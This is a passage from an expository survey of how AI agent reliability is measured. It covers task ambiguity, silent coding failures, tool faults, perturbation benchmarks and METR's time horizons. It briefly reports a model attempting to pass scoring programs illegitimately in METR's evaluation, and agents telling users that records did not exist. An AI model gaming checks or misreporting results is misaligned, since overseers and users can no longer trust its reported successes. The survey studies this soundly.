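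Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar view of OSWorld by inspecting its tasks. It judged about 10% of them invalid because of serious errors and found many others ambiguous. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was too vague to be fair. An agent that chose differently from run to run would look unreliable, although both readings were reasonable.

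Clarifying the instructions raised pass^3 by 12.2 points for GPT-5, 6.1 for Claude and 2.5 for Kimi, though Kimi's gain was not significant by McNemar's test. These gains overstate how much inconsistency the original wording had caused, because some tasks went from failing every run to passing every run. On the Shenzhen task, for example, the agents were perfectly consistent both before and after the rewriting. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3 shrank by about a seventh for GPT-5 and a third for Claude, but grew for Kimi. Much of the disagreement therefore remained after the instructions stated what the grader required.

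Different plans may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare earlier successful and failed runs of each clarified task and write advice for the next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, although Kimi's gain was not significant. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round, then recovered to 66.2% after the second. The researchers suspect that Claude received incomplete advice because it often worked through code, whose effects were not visible in the screenshots used for the comparison.

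### Wrong in every run

Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong result. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) studied this in coding agents, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Four models attempted each task five times with the same simple scaffold. Mehta recorded how often each agent submitted a patch (a proposed code change) and how often the patch passed the project's tests. A "silent semantic failure" is a task on which the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and none of them passed.

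| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Silent failures, of 50 tasks | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Mehta calls the difference between the first two columns the submit-rate trap. Someone choosing by completed runs would pick GPT-5 over Gemini, although Gemini solved slightly more tasks. Gemini's lead is within the margin of error, but the gap between the 100% of runs GPT-5 completed and the 44% it solved is not. Published coding benchmarks avoid the trap by running tests. It matters more for a company monitoring agents at work, which rarely has a trustworthy test for every bug and may have to rely on whether the agent finished.

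Mehta argues that the agents made the same mistake each time, because the five failed patches for a task resembled each other far more than patches for unrelated tasks. This comparison is weak because any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same code. GPT-5's silently failing patches had a textual similarity of 0.27, while its patches across all tasks averaged 0.29 on what appears to be the same measure. The case studies are more convincing. In one, the astronomy library Astropy was automatically converting a certain kind of table column. Claude spent 30 to 50 steps per run adding a warning that this behaviour would change, but the tests required the conversion to be removed, so all five patches failed. GPT-5 made the same choice in about seven steps.

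The agents had a reason to add a warning. Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin* reproduces the original issue, whose author proposed adding a warning first and removing the conversion in a later version. The author also remarked that it might be nice to save six months in this process. The reference solution removes the conversion immediately. As on OSWorld, the agents consistently failed because they chose a defensible interpretation that the grader rejected.

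Flawed tasks are common among the ones that models fail. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the bug report did not mention.

However, bad tests can't explain all of Mehta's silent failures. Every model failed every run on only eight of the 50 tasks, so at least 11 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures and 25 of Llama's 33 were on tasks whose tests accepted another model's patch. But the other model may have seen the official fix in training, which weakens this argument. OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the code that the Astropy fix removes.

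In another experiment, Mehta applied the official fix to ten tasks in advance and gave the agents the old bug reports, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models still submitted edits in most runs, from 60% for GPT-5 to 90% for the worst model.

### The same forbidden step

In a similar case, *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 quality-control tasks using factory data, in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a capability index, which measures how well a process keeps within its permitted limits, means little if the process is unstable. In 18 of the tasks, the agent should respond to a failed check by changing its approach, such as by looking for the cause of the instability.

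Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on these 18 tasks, and the best, GPT-5.6-luna, passed two of them in all three runs. Eight of the eleven also had a pass@3 of zero, which means they consistently failed every task in every run, so most of the zeros were not due to erratic results. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the agent computed capability indices after the data had ruled them out.

The scoring makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the final report rejects the result. Quality experts reviewed 32 decisions from across the benchmark that had been marked wrong for this reason. The report relied on the invalid analysis in 17 of them, and in the other 15 it withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

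Instructions also affected the agents' decisions. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified early stop would count as a finished job, GPT-6 Astra's share of correct decisions after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its share of correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% after failed checks, so the original wording can't fully explain the wrong decisions there.

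### What agreement is worth

Agreement between runs is some evidence of correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required facts from several paragraphs. When an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right on 82% to 87% of questions, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, it was right on 41% to 65%. This is partly because hard questions cause both variation and errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association disappeared for Claude, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and remained substantial only for Gemini.

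In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), runs were correct 90.2% of the time where agents chose their tools most consistently and 61.2% where they chose them least consistently. Consistency in the details agents entered into the tools, such as the phrasing of a search, did not predict success.

An operator can use disagreement between runs to decide when to call in a person. In Mehta's question-answering experiment, GPT-5 got 79.6% of questions right in single runs. When it answered only if three runs agreed, it answered 55% of the questions and got 88.1% of those right. Claude and Llama improved similarly, while Gemini gained about one point. Taking a majority vote on every question added at most two points for any model, since a vote can't correct an error that most runs share. The tools in this experiment only looked up information, but an agent that changes records would have to do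 its repeated runs on copies.

Agreement between runs alone doesn't show that an answer is right. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agents followed nearly the same steps each time and usually reached an answer that the grader marked wrong. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can improve qualities of software other than its function, one agent built on GPT-4.1 averaged an improvement of exactly 0.0 in all five rounds.

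To find errors of this kind, an operator has to check some results against an independent standard, and repeated errors are the easiest to catch this way. For each of the 19 coding tasks that GPT-5 silently failed, running the tests on any one of the five patches would have exposed the failure, while counting submitted patches would have missed it no matter how many runs there were.

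## Rephrased requests and failing tools: ReliabilityBench

Repeating a task under the same conditions can't show how an agent copes when a customer words the request differently or a tool breaks. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) aims to measure consistency and both kinds of robustness in one score by combining pass^k with two older software-testing methods.

### Two borrowed methods

Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for two inputs are related as they should be, which helps when nobody knows the correct output for either input. For example, a tester may not know exactly how positive a film review is, but a paraphrase of it should get the same rating. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three language models.

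Gupta adapts the idea to agents by comparing final states instead of texts. Let S₀ be the database before a run, S the database after the agent has handled the original request, and S′ the database after it has handled a reworded one. If v is a program that returns 1 when the task is done and 0 when it is not, then

v(S₀, S) = v(S₀, S′)

Like τ-bench, ReliabilityBench defines success for every task in advance, so it doesn't need this relation to grade a run. It mainly borrows a list of changes that should make no difference, such as synonyms, reordered conditions, different date formats and added irrelevant details.

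Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a live system. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's ChaosMonkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Engineers who test the live system don't have to build a realistic copy. Gupta injects faults into simulated tools, so the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real service.

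### One booking, reworded and interrupted

Gupta calls the combined score the reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = the average of pass^k over all tasks, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ

Here k is the number of runs that must all succeed, and ε is the level of change to the request. The agent receives the original request at ε = 0. Level 0.1 allows synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions, and level 0.2 adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. These levels are labels, so a request at 0.2 is not twice as hard to understand as one at 0.1. λ is roughly the share of tool calls that go wrong, which is 17.5% at λ = 0.2.

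One task reads "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The database holds two such flights, one for 500 and one for 300, and the run passes if Bob has a confirmed reservation on the cheaper one. A medium rewording, which leaves the correct reservation unchanged, might be "Bob is visiting his sister. Get him the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on the 6th, no, the 5th of January 2026."

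Suppose the agent finds the right flight and calls the tool to confirm it, but the fault injector returns a timeout message instead of running the tool. The agent will probably succeed if it tries again, but the run fails if it gives up or wrongly reports that the flight is booked. For this task to count towards R(2, 0.2, 0.2), Bob must have his reservation at the end of both runs. Agents averaged 5.4 tool calls in travel tasks, and the chance of at least one fault in five calls is 62%.

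In ReliabilityBench, an interrupted call never runs, so a retry is always safe. A real timeout can be harder to handle because the airline may have confirmed the booking before the reply was lost, and a second call could then book Bob twice.

### 1,280 runs

The experiment used 20 tasks in four domains: scheduling, travel, customer support and an online shop. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each with two scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion also has the model reflect on its failures and revise its approach. Each model completed 480 runs, covering three levels of wording and two levels of faults, with two runs per setting. Another 320 runs each tested a single type of fault.

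The table converts the main results back into counts. Its last column gives the p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The calculation treats every run or fault as independent.

| Comparison | Successes | Rates | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original against medium rewording | 155 and 141 of 160 | 96.9% and 88.1% | 0.005 |
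| GPT-4o, original against medium rewording | 152 and 142 of 160 | 95.0% and 88.8% | 0.06 |
| ReAct against Reflexion, medium rewording (Gemini) | 72 and 69 of 80 | 90.0% and 86.3% | 0.6 |
| ReAct against Reflexion, recovery from faults | 38 of 47 and 35 of 52 | 80.9% and 67.3% | 0.2 |
| Timeouts only against rate limits only | 79 and 75 of 80 | 98.8% and 93.8% | 0.2 |

Only the drop for Gemini under rewording stands out clearly from noise, and even that is less certain than its p-value suggests. The 160 runs at each level come from the same 20 tasks, with eight runs per task. Medium rewording caused 14 extra failures, and two tasks going from always succeeding to always failing would account for 16. Gupta doesn't publish results by task, so readers can't tell whether rewording caused a few failures on many tasks or consistent failure on a couple. GPT-4o's similar drop doesn't help distinguish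 these possibilities, because it attempted the same tasks. Gupta also doesn't describe a check that each rewording left the task unambiguous, and a botched correction to a date could make a good agent fail.

More tasks would have helped. Gemini's 480 runs cost 12 cents, so running a hundred times as many tasks would have cost only about $12, not counting the work of writing them.

Gupta concludes that simpler scaffolds hold up better under stress and suggests that reflection may worsen the effects of faults. The difference in recovery is 13.5 percentage points in ReAct's favour, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +31. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) provides some support for a weaker claim, that reflection alone does not make recovery reliable.

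### Claims that the tables don't support

The published results show smaller gaps than Gupta's claim that pass@1 overestimates reliability by 20–40%. The surface starts at 96.88% and falls to 84.0% in the hardest setting, which combines medium rewording with faults, so the starting figure is 15% too high for that setting. In the breakdown by domain, the largest overestimate is 17%, from a pass@1 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75%. No single percentage could be right in general, because the gap depends on k.

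Gupta also claims that faults reduce reliability more steeply than rewording does, but the reported drops are the same. ReAct fell 7.5 points and Reflexion 10.0 points under both faults and medium rewording. The matching figures may be a duplication error. In the separate test of fault types, agents facing a mixture of faults succeeded in 77 of 80 runs (96.3%), almost the same as the 96.9% for original wording, so the experiment offers little evidence that these faults did much harm.

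Some of the figures also don't fit the stated design. With five tasks per domain and two runs of each, no domain could have a success rate of 87.5%. Gupta gives 96.88% as the score without rewording or faults, but that figure matches 155 of 160 runs, half of which included faults. The two models' scores in the column labelled pass^2 differ by 0.62 points. That matches a difference of three runs in 480 but is impossible between two shares of 240 pairs, so the column probably contains plain success rates. If so, the main results hardly measure consistency.

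These problems don't affect the definition of R, which other testers could use with more tasks and a larger k. They would do better to report the individual points than Gupta's summary figure, the "surface volume", because its formula integrates over every ε and λ up to 1, while the experiment stopped at 0.2.

### How real tools fail

A 17.5% fault rate for tool calls is probably far higher than most companies see. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on monitoring data from more than a thousand customers, reports errors in 5% of language-model calls in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March, so Gupta was right to include them. But these errors occurred in calls to models, while ReliabilityBench disrupts only calls to tools. Another benchmark, AgentChaos, injects faults into model calls and reports drops in pass@1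 of up to 50 points, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

A high fault rate is reasonable in a stress test, since rare faults would take many runs to observe, but the kinds of fault matter more. Many agents reach their tools through servers that use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) read 833 confirmed fault reports from such servers and sorted them into 27 groups, with faults such as a setting that the server accepts but then ignores. The 55 developers they surveyed had encountered 20 of these groups on average. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), three categories of configuration and server-setting faults made up 88% of the labels. Such faults usually persist until somebody fixes them, so an agent can't get past them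 by retrying. However, bug reports don't show how often a fault occurs in use, and a brief timeout may never be reported.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested live commercial services from 27 vendors. On one people-search service, a query for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same query with "vice_president" returned no people and no error. When the researchers wrote the company size with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people.

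The researchers made 219 altered calls. When a machine-readable list or format defined the permitted values, all 111 calls that the service couldn't interpret produced an error. When only a sentence in the documentation described those values, 44 of 61 such calls failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked calls before passing them on, so the comparison shows the value of such checks more than the honesty of vendors. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, and they published an identifier for every call.

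They also gave twelve models ordinary search tasks on these services. The agent ended up with an empty result in 94 conversations. It tried another value in 11 of them and never found the records. In 41% of the 94, it told the user that no such records existed. For one parameter, the error had occurred in all 88 attempts. It disappeared when the researchers added the permitted values to the tool's definition.

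At λ = 0.2, half of the faults that ReliabilityBench injects are silent (truncated results, outdated data or changed formats). But Gupta counts only explicit errors as "faults encountered", so the recovery rates for ReAct and Reflexion seem to leave out the faults that an agent is most likely to miss.

### Errors with and without a message

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separated noticing a fault from recovering from it. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar services. Six models attempted the tasks in 1,920 trials, and each faulty trial was meant to contain one fault. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%.

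An LLM judge read what the agent wrote after the fault and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told whether there had been a fault, and it agreed with a human on 86% of 92 trials. To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state with that of a fault-free run by the same model. This avoids blaming the fault for failures on tasks that the model could never do. Two fault-free runs may also end differently, so Kraishan used the rate at which they agreed as the baseline.

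| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state. The final state differed in 40% of runs with a timeout, but the baseline for fault-free repeats with the same model was already 37%. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also suggests that explicit errors do limited harm, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 encountered errors at similar rates in the business-software tasks it completed and in those it failed.

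Agents missed about two fifths of the wrong values, but these values hardly affected the final state. Kraishan explains that an agent often only reads such a value and repeats it to the user. If a tool returns the wrong fare, the database may end up correct even though the agent tells the customer the wrong price. Silent faults do more damage when later steps depend on them. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), where agents must find another way to complete the task after a fault, recovery rates were 37% lower for silent faults than for explicit errors.

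Kraishan also compared three reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length before answering. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally well. Telling agents to check every tool result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models.

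### Newer models and altered information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent models. It uses 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with twelve altered versions of every task. Each version changes one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, information carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. The change removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or inserts an error. One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the agent's goal was unchanged and still achievable.

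All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and legal work, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, a relative loss of 21.8%. On Toolathlon, which involves everyday software, it fell from 25.0 to 18.4, a relative loss of 26.4%. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped from 85.5 to 80.6 on APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 88.0 to 47.0.

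These losses are larger than Gupta's, but the changes are also harder for the agent to handle. If the request lacks a necessary fact, the agent has to notice and ask for it, and such requests were by far the most damaging change on Toolathlon. The test therefore measures how agents handle bad information as well as harmless variation. It can't rank the models precisely, because each model attempted every version only once. Claude Opus 5's 32% on the unaltered Toolathlon tasks is 8 successes in 25, which is compatible with a true rate from 17% to 52%.

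How much performance drops also depends on how testers choose their perturbations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, report an average drop of 20.8% across 24 models, with four runs per task. They took the types of disturbance from logs of real use, but tuned the instructions for generating them to lower the performance of one strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The result shows that every model has weaknesses, but not how much performance would drop under ordinary disturbances.

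Xu and colleagues also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never flagged a possible problem, and it did not identify its instructions, background information or tools as possibly faulty in any of the 30. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the result.

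## How long a task can be at a required success rate: METR's time horizon

A customer-service request like those in τ-bench takes a person minutes, but companies also want agents to do jobs that take a person hours or days. A longer job gives the agent more chances to make a mistake it can't undo, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, combines the two in its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability.

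### From human hours to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task.

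Agents attempt the same tasks with the same instructions, and a program scores the result. METR now runs each agent six times per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives a figure of about eight. For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's probability of success on tasks of that length, and α and β are the two numbers that best fit the agent's results. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and each doubling of t multiplies these odds by e^(−β). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the horizon at success rate q as the human time at which p equals q. Solving the equation for t gives

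t(q) = 2^[(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β]

For q = 50% the logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as recorded in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The curve through these two points has α = 4.01 and β = 0.565, and gives a 26% chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's contractors come to each task without knowing the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's time. A new hire or a freelancer is a fairer comparison.

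### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The original study used 170 tasks and found a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, one of the best models at the time. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems could automate many tasks that take people a month within five years.

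METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of older models. The table shows some of its results and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra reported.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
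| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower end. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly saturated the suite, so few tasks are hard enough to show where its success rate falls to one half. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

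Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. With the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons, because an error that scales every time equally also scales every horizon equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR does not do, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

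Cheating can affect the estimate more than any of these. In a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to pass the scoring program illegitimately. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the 50% horizon as 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

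METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the problem that affected the 31 longest tasks now affects most of the scale.

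### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

METR publishes time horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates, although few companies would delegate work to an agent that fails half the time. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human completion times are hard to get. The estimate would also be more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the analysis.

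To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of a certain length, a tester needs to see it complete 299 different tasks of that length without a failure. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. If a faulty grader made three of those impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98.7%.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. An operator can use this to estimate how fast a 99% horizon might be growing, but not how long it is today.

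### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life:

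S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t. For GPT-5, with h = 137 minutes, the chance of failure is about 0.5% per minute. This is the engineers' formula for R(N), the reliability over the next N requests, with minutes in place of requests.

Setting S(t) equal to q and solving for t gives

t(q) = h × log₂(1/q)

so the 80% horizon is 0.32h, the 90% horizon 0.15h and the 99% horizon 0.014h. If Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. Its confidence interval stretches the latter figure from about 5 to 57 minutes. For the 99% horizon to reach the length that the 50% horizon has now, it would have to grow 69-fold, which takes about six doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is 22 months.

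Measured 80% horizons provide a first test. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR reported a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's original suite, a ratio of 0.36. For GPT-5, the horizons were 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The table extends both methods to higher success rates. The 50% figures and the two 80% figures under "logistic" are METR's, and the rest are calculated from the formulas.

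| Success rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, logistic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, constant hazard | GPT-5, logistic | GPT-5, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 min | 55 min | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 20 min | 18 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 11 min | 8 min | 9 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 1.9 min | 0.8 min | 0.5 min | 2.0 min |

Ord's formula fits the older model well and overestimates GPT-5's 80% horizon by three quarters. But at 99%, the logistic curves oddly give the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon four times as long as GPT-5's. Small errors in the slope β cause large errors this far from the 50% point, so neither column reliably shows what an agent can do 99% of the time.

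The measured ratios may be mostly noise. The GPT-5 figures predate METR's March 2026 correction to its curve fitting. Nguyen and Fithian found that curves with the same β for every agent predicted held-out results better than METR's separate curves on eleven of twelve measures. With a common β, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is the same for all agents.

They also found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ surprisingly little in difficulty for AI, so difficulty increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both of the 80% horizons above are in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in an agent's success rate changes the horizon a lot.

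### Evidence against a constant rate

METR's results on individual tasks fit a constant failure rate less well than the ratios do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a constant 0.5% chance of failing in each minute and attempted each task six times, at most 7% of these tasks would have had the same result every time, compared with the roughly two thirds that METR observed.

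A milder version of the model, in which each task has its own constant failure rate, is consistent with this evidence. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its combined 50% horizon is then 68 minutes and its 80% horizon 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.20. When different rates are mixed in the same proportions at every task length, the ratio is always below 0.32, and GPT-5 departs from Ord's formula in that direction. But an operator would then need to know the failure rates for the tasks at hand, which can't be worked out from the 50% horizon alone.

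The failure rate may also change within a run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate in later steps for models that do not reason at length before answering. Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed relatively accurate even at the hundredth turn. Agents can also adapt to their mistakes, and Kwa and colleagues name this ability as one of the main causes of the growth in horizons. An agent that often recovers may make many errors per minute but rarely fail the task, and its failure rate need not stay constant.

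### Repeated success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) object in *Beyond pass@1* that a 50% horizon doesn't show whether an agent is consistent or erratic. An agent with a two-hour horizon may solve the same half of two-hour tasks every time, or it may have a 50% chance of solving any of them on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in pass@1.

The objection is correct for the published horizon, but it can be answered with METR's data because METR runs every task more than once. Khanal and colleagues mistakenly list the study as having one run per task. GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks near its horizon in all six runs. The erratic agent would do so for only 1.6% of them, so GPT-5 is much closer to the steady agent.

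They propose a reliability decay curve, which plots pass^k against task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long they estimated a human would take. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table shows success rates with the simpler scaffold for four of the models, and the average for all ten.

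| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, and their ranking changed. GLM-4.5 Air was best on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Llama and Qwen were level on the shortest tasks but 20 points apart on the longest.

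However, these are plain success rates. Khanal and colleagues define the curve by pass^k but don't publish it in that form. Each group has 99 tasks and every model's rate is a multiple of 1/99, which suggests that each task contributed one result instead of three. The experiment therefore shows that success declines as tasks get longer, but not how much faster repeated success declines.

Khanal and colleagues' variance amplification factor divides the variance of success rates across long tasks by the variance across short ones. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so the factor adds little information beyond the averages. GLM-4.5 Air averaged 90.7% on the two shorter groups of tasks and 72.7% on the two longer ones, which implies a factor of 2.35, close to the published 2.37. Khanal and colleagues recommend choosing models with a high factor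 as well as a high success rate on long tasks. But an agent whose success rate drops from 95% on short tasks to 75% on long ones would have a factor of 3.9, while one that stays at 95% would have a factor of 1.

They also conclude that success falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict, and infer that errors cause further errors. Their calculation treats tasks in the 30–120 minute group as four times as long as the shortest ones, so Qwen3 30B, which scored 75.8% on the shortest, should score 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33%. It scored 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts, and the average success rate rose slightly in the longest group. Their second example, Mistral Nemo, scored below the prediction on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes but above it on the next group.

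They also report that 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs in the shortest group ended before it finished the first part of the task, compared with 25% in the longest group. This could equally mean long tasks are harder from the start.

Human time is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit for completed parts, the average score in programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a single failure rate per human minute can't describe both kinds of work.

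Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% to the 92.9% it achieves on short tasks. That estimate holds only if all but one of the parts are certain to succeed. If a task has four parts and each has a 92.9% chance of success, all four succeed only 74% of the time, less often than the unsplit task. Splitting helps when someone can check each part and repeat the ones that failed.

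### Messier work

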